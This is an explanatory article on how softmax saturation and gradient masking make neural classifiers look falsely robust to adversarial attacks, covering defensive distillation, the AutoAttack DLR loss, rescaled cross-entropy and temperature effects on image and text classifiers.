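Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, which is the same for a weight of 0.12 as for two billionths, so a small gradient is not a problem in itself. Rounding is a problem because the 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, which makes the computed confidence exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. An attacker who can only query the network then sees the same confidence whether a change cuts the margin from 60 to 20 or does nothing.

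An attack that computes gradients can continue for longer, because 32-bit numbers can lie much closer to 0 than to 1. Above a margin of about 17, the gradient no longer helps the attack lower the correct logit, but it still helps raise the rival logit. At a margin of about 104, the rival's weight rounds to zero too, so the gradient is zero for every pixel and the attack has no direction to follow. This is an extreme case of gradient masking, in which an attack fails because its gradients are uninformative, even though adversarial images exist.

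### Defensive distillation

The best-known example is defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015. It takes four steps:

1. Train a network with its logits divided by a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record its probabilities for every training image at the same temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce these probabilities, again at that temperature.
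4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

This appeared to work very well on handwritten digits. In the original tests, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, showed that the attacks on distilled networks were failing for numerical reasons. A network trained at a temperature of 100, with its logits divided by 100, learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. When it then runs at a temperature of 1, the logits are no longer scaled down. Their summed absolute size averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. In most cases, the probabilities of the nine wrong classes were so small that they rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and so did the gradients.

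Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that search the logits instead. Their attack raises the logit of a chosen wrong class above all the others while keeping the perturbation small. It succeeded on every image, with and without distillation. On handwritten digits, distillation raised the average $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2, and across temperatures from 1 to 100 this size had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). They conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That slightly overstates the case for CIFAR-10, where the average perturbation rose from 0.33 to 0.60, but the attack's 100% success rate is still far above the 0.5% first reported.

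Carlini and Wagner's explanation doesn't cover every failed attack. Dividing the logits by the training temperature before the search fixed one older gradient-based attack, but FGSM still failed with the same change, and they could not explain why.

Confidence can be a poor search signal even on an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on handwritten digits, including two that differ only in whether they use probabilities or logits. Minimizing either one closes the gap between the chosen wrong class and the strongest other class. For randomly chosen wrong classes, the probability version succeeded on 44% of images and the logit version on 100%. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but its perturbations were about 25% larger than those of the logit version. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to a gradient that averages about a millionth near the original image and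 about 1/2 near the adversarial one, and is therefore hard to balance against the size of the perturbation.

### The AutoAttack loss

Croce and Hein designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits at all. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j\neq y} z_j}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin, so DLR is positive only if the label is wrong. Multiplying all the logits by a constant multiplies both numerator and denominator, and the constant cancels. For the cat photograph with logits of 3.0, 2.0 and 0.5, DLR is −1/2.5, or −0.4. If the logits were ten times larger, true-label confidence would rise from 0.69 to 0.99995, but DLR would still be −0.4.

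A version of DLR that aims at one wrong class at a time is part of AutoAttack, the ensemble that RobustBench uses. AutoAttack also includes a cross-entropy attack, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack, which needs only queries. These are Croce and Hein's results for some of the residual networks they tested, all of them published defences:

| Network | Images | Clean accuracy | Under cross-entropy attack | Under targeted DLR attack | Under all four attacks |
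|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.22% |
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 | 80.89% | 57.07% | 43.50% | 43.48% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 87.03% | 51.72% | 49.32% | 49.25% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 63.4% | 31.0% | 27.7% | 27.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 looks much more robust than the ResNet-50 under the cross-entropy attack alone, but the ResNet-50 is more robust under all four attacks combined, at practically the same budget. A weak search can therefore reverse a ranking of networks by error rate.

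For the ResNet-18, Croce and Hein confirmed that the scale of the logits was responsible. At the original scale, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. When they divided the logits by a constant before the search, the same cross-entropy attack found far more adversarial images. They report no such test for the ResNet-110, so something else in that defence may also have interfered with the attack.

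Failures this large are unusual. Under an automatically adjusted version of PGD, 43 networks averaged 54.00% accuracy with cross-entropy and 48.53% with untargeted DLR. Many of these networks had trained on attacked images, which tends to lower confidence, so they should be less prone to saturation. But such networks can still saturate. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) points out that a network can correct its mistakes on attacked images by enlarging its weights, which inflates the logits and can make the gradient vanish.

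Cross-entropy was a better search objective than DLR on all nine randomized defences that Croce and Hein tested. On a DenseNet-121 whose output jumps abruptly as the image changes, accuracy was 32.34% under the targeted DLR attack and 20.44% under Square Attack. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes another problem with attacks on the margin. The gradients of the correct logit and the rival logit can differ greatly in size, and the larger one then determines the direction of the attack. On several defended networks, an attack that only raised the largest rival logit did better than one that used the whole margin.

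### Choosing the best confidence for the search

Another solution keeps cross-entropy but changes the confidence at which its gradient is computed. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, rescale each image's logits before every step. They divide the logits by the gap between the two largest, which is the margin if the network classifies the image correctly, and multiply them by a number $t$. A small $t$ shrinks the whole gradient, and a large $t$ pushes the confidence towards 1. They choose the $t$ that makes the gradient largest relative to the rounding error.

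With two classes and a correct label, the quantity to maximize is proportional to $t/(1+e^t)$, where $t$ is the rescaled margin. Setting the derivative to zero gives $t = 1+e^{-t}$, so $t$ is about 1.28. The search therefore runs at a confidence of about 0.78 on every such image, however overconfident the network is.

Yu and colleagues compared this loss with plain cross-entropy in 100-step attacks. Their tests include the defence that had misled the cross-entropy attack on Croce and Hein's ResNet-18:

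| Network | Images | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy | Rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, as in Croce and Hein | CIFAR-10 | 81.30% | 79.12% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| ResNet-18, fast adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 83.34% | 45.75% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, extra unlabelled data | CIFAR-10 | 89.69% | 61.60% | 59.70% | 59.53% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 62.56% | 32.16% | 30.08% | 29.22% |

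Rescaling cut accuracy under attack by 39 points on the first network but by only about 2 points on each of the others. The exact choice of $t$ matters little, since fixing it at 1 gave an accuracy of 40.15% on the first network, almost the same as with the best $t$. Rounding error may not explain the whole drop, because rescaling also changes how much weight the search gives to each rival class.

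### Changing only the temperature

The clearest evidence comes from text classifiers rather than image classifiers. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained DeBERTa, a language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative, then lowered its temperature. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed at 88.96%, but average confidence on them rose from 97.08% to 99.98%. They then ran four attacks that change words or characters in the review.

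The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the unmodified, overconfident classifier on adversarial reviews. To find these reviews, the attacker recalibrates a copy of the classifier on labelled clean reviews and uses the copy in the search.

| Attack | Original classifier | Lower temperature | Lower temperature, search on recalibrated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% |
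| TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% |

Changing the temperature can't change the predicted label, so every review that fooled the original classifier would also fool the overconfident one. If Raina and colleagues had reused the PWWS reviews, accuracy would have been 20.42% again. They instead ran the attack again on the overconfident classifier and got 59.29%, a difference of almost 39 points that comes entirely from the attack's search.

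Underconfidence can also make a classifier look harder to attack. At a very high temperature, the classifier's average confidence was 50.00007%, so close to 1/2 that there are only about a dozen 32-bit floating-point numbers between them. Accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.11% to 32.18%. Ordinary recalibration removed hardly any of this increase, but choosing the temperature at which the attack worked best brought accuracy down to 21.98%.

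A developer can also create the illusion of robustness by accident. One adversarial training method appeared to raise accuracy under the PWWS attack to 61.07%, but accuracy fell to 23.08% after recalibration. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step that normalizes gradients during training. A more conventional form of adversarial training reached 26.70%, which is far below the first method's apparent accuracy but above its recalibrated accuracy.

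These percentages don't apply to images, because a text attack has a limited number of possible edits, whereas an image attack can adjust every pixel slightly. But the mechanism is the same for any attack that uses the network's confidence, including query-based attacks on images.

### A ResNet-50 trained at a high temperature

A recent image study repeats part of the recipe for defensive distillation. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained ResNet-50s from scratch at different temperatures, then used and attacked them at a temperature of 1. They compared a 20-step PGD attack on cross-entropy with an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's, both at a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

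| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

Xuan and colleagues describe the high accuracy under PGD as enhanced robustness, although they acknowledge that it doesn't hold against targeted attacks. The last column shows that much of it doesn't hold against untargeted attacks either. At a training temperature of 100, PGD missed adversarial versions of at least 57% of the test images. The true share is probably higher, because the Carlini and Wagner attack seems weak here. On the network trained at a temperature of 1, it left 19.19% of images correctly classified, while PGD left none.

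They attribute the result to the network's features, which lie about equally far from every wrong class and so give the attack no clear direction. But they also note that the gradient is small, and their plots show that PGD hardly changed the logits of the networks trained at high temperatures. Both observations are consistent with a stalled search, as is the sudden jump in accuracy between training temperatures of 10 and 30. If an image's margin grew from 50 to 150, for example, the rival class's weight would shrink from a number that 32-bit arithmetic can store to one that it rounds to zero.

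Xuan and colleagues ran the attacks at a temperature of 1 to avoid weakening the gradients. But this weakens the gradients of a network trained at a temperature of 100, because its logits remain large. Xuan and colleagues don't report a simple test of this, which would be to divide the logits by 100 during the PGD search and then check the resulting images on the original network.

Training at a high temperature might still provide some real robustness. When Raina and colleagues trained their text classifier at a temperature of 200, its accuracy under the PWWS attack rose from 21.36% to 31.49%, even when the attacker recalibrated the model. This gain is useful but much smaller than the jump from 0% to 94.29% on CIFAR-10.

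The results at a training temperature of 1 also suggest that ordinary overconfidence offers little protection. Guo and colleagues found moderate overconfidence in residual networks, but it is far from saturation, and PGD usually succeeds easily against a standard ResNet-50.

### When temperature changes the error rate

Error rate is independent of temperature only for a fixed set of perturbed images. If the evaluator reruns the attack after changing the temperature, it may produce different images and a different error rate. The network's true robust accuracy stays the same, but poor calibration can loosen the attack's upper bound on that accuracy.

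Confidence drop is not an independent check on the error rate, because both are measured on the same images. When an attack stalls, those images barely change, so both measures are low. Even when the attack makes progress, saturation can keep the confidence drop small. An evaluator who can read the logits can detect this progress from the margin.

Calibrating the network before the attack helps, but one temperature for all images can leave the easiest ones saturated. A loss such as DLR, or a separate scale for each image, avoids this. The evaluator can also search at several temperatures and count the attack on an image as successful if any search makes the original network misclassify it.

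A network can also be tested with adversarial images made on another network, because this requires no gradients from the network under evaluation. Carlini and Wagner made images that an ordinary network misclassified by a large margin and showed them to a distilled network. Nearly all the images fooled the distilled network once the required margin reached 40, compared with 20 for a second ordinary network. But transfer can still understate how vulnerable a network is. When Raina and colleagues transferred adversarial reviews from an ordinary classifier to an overconfident one, accuracy fell, but less than when the attacker corrected the temperature.
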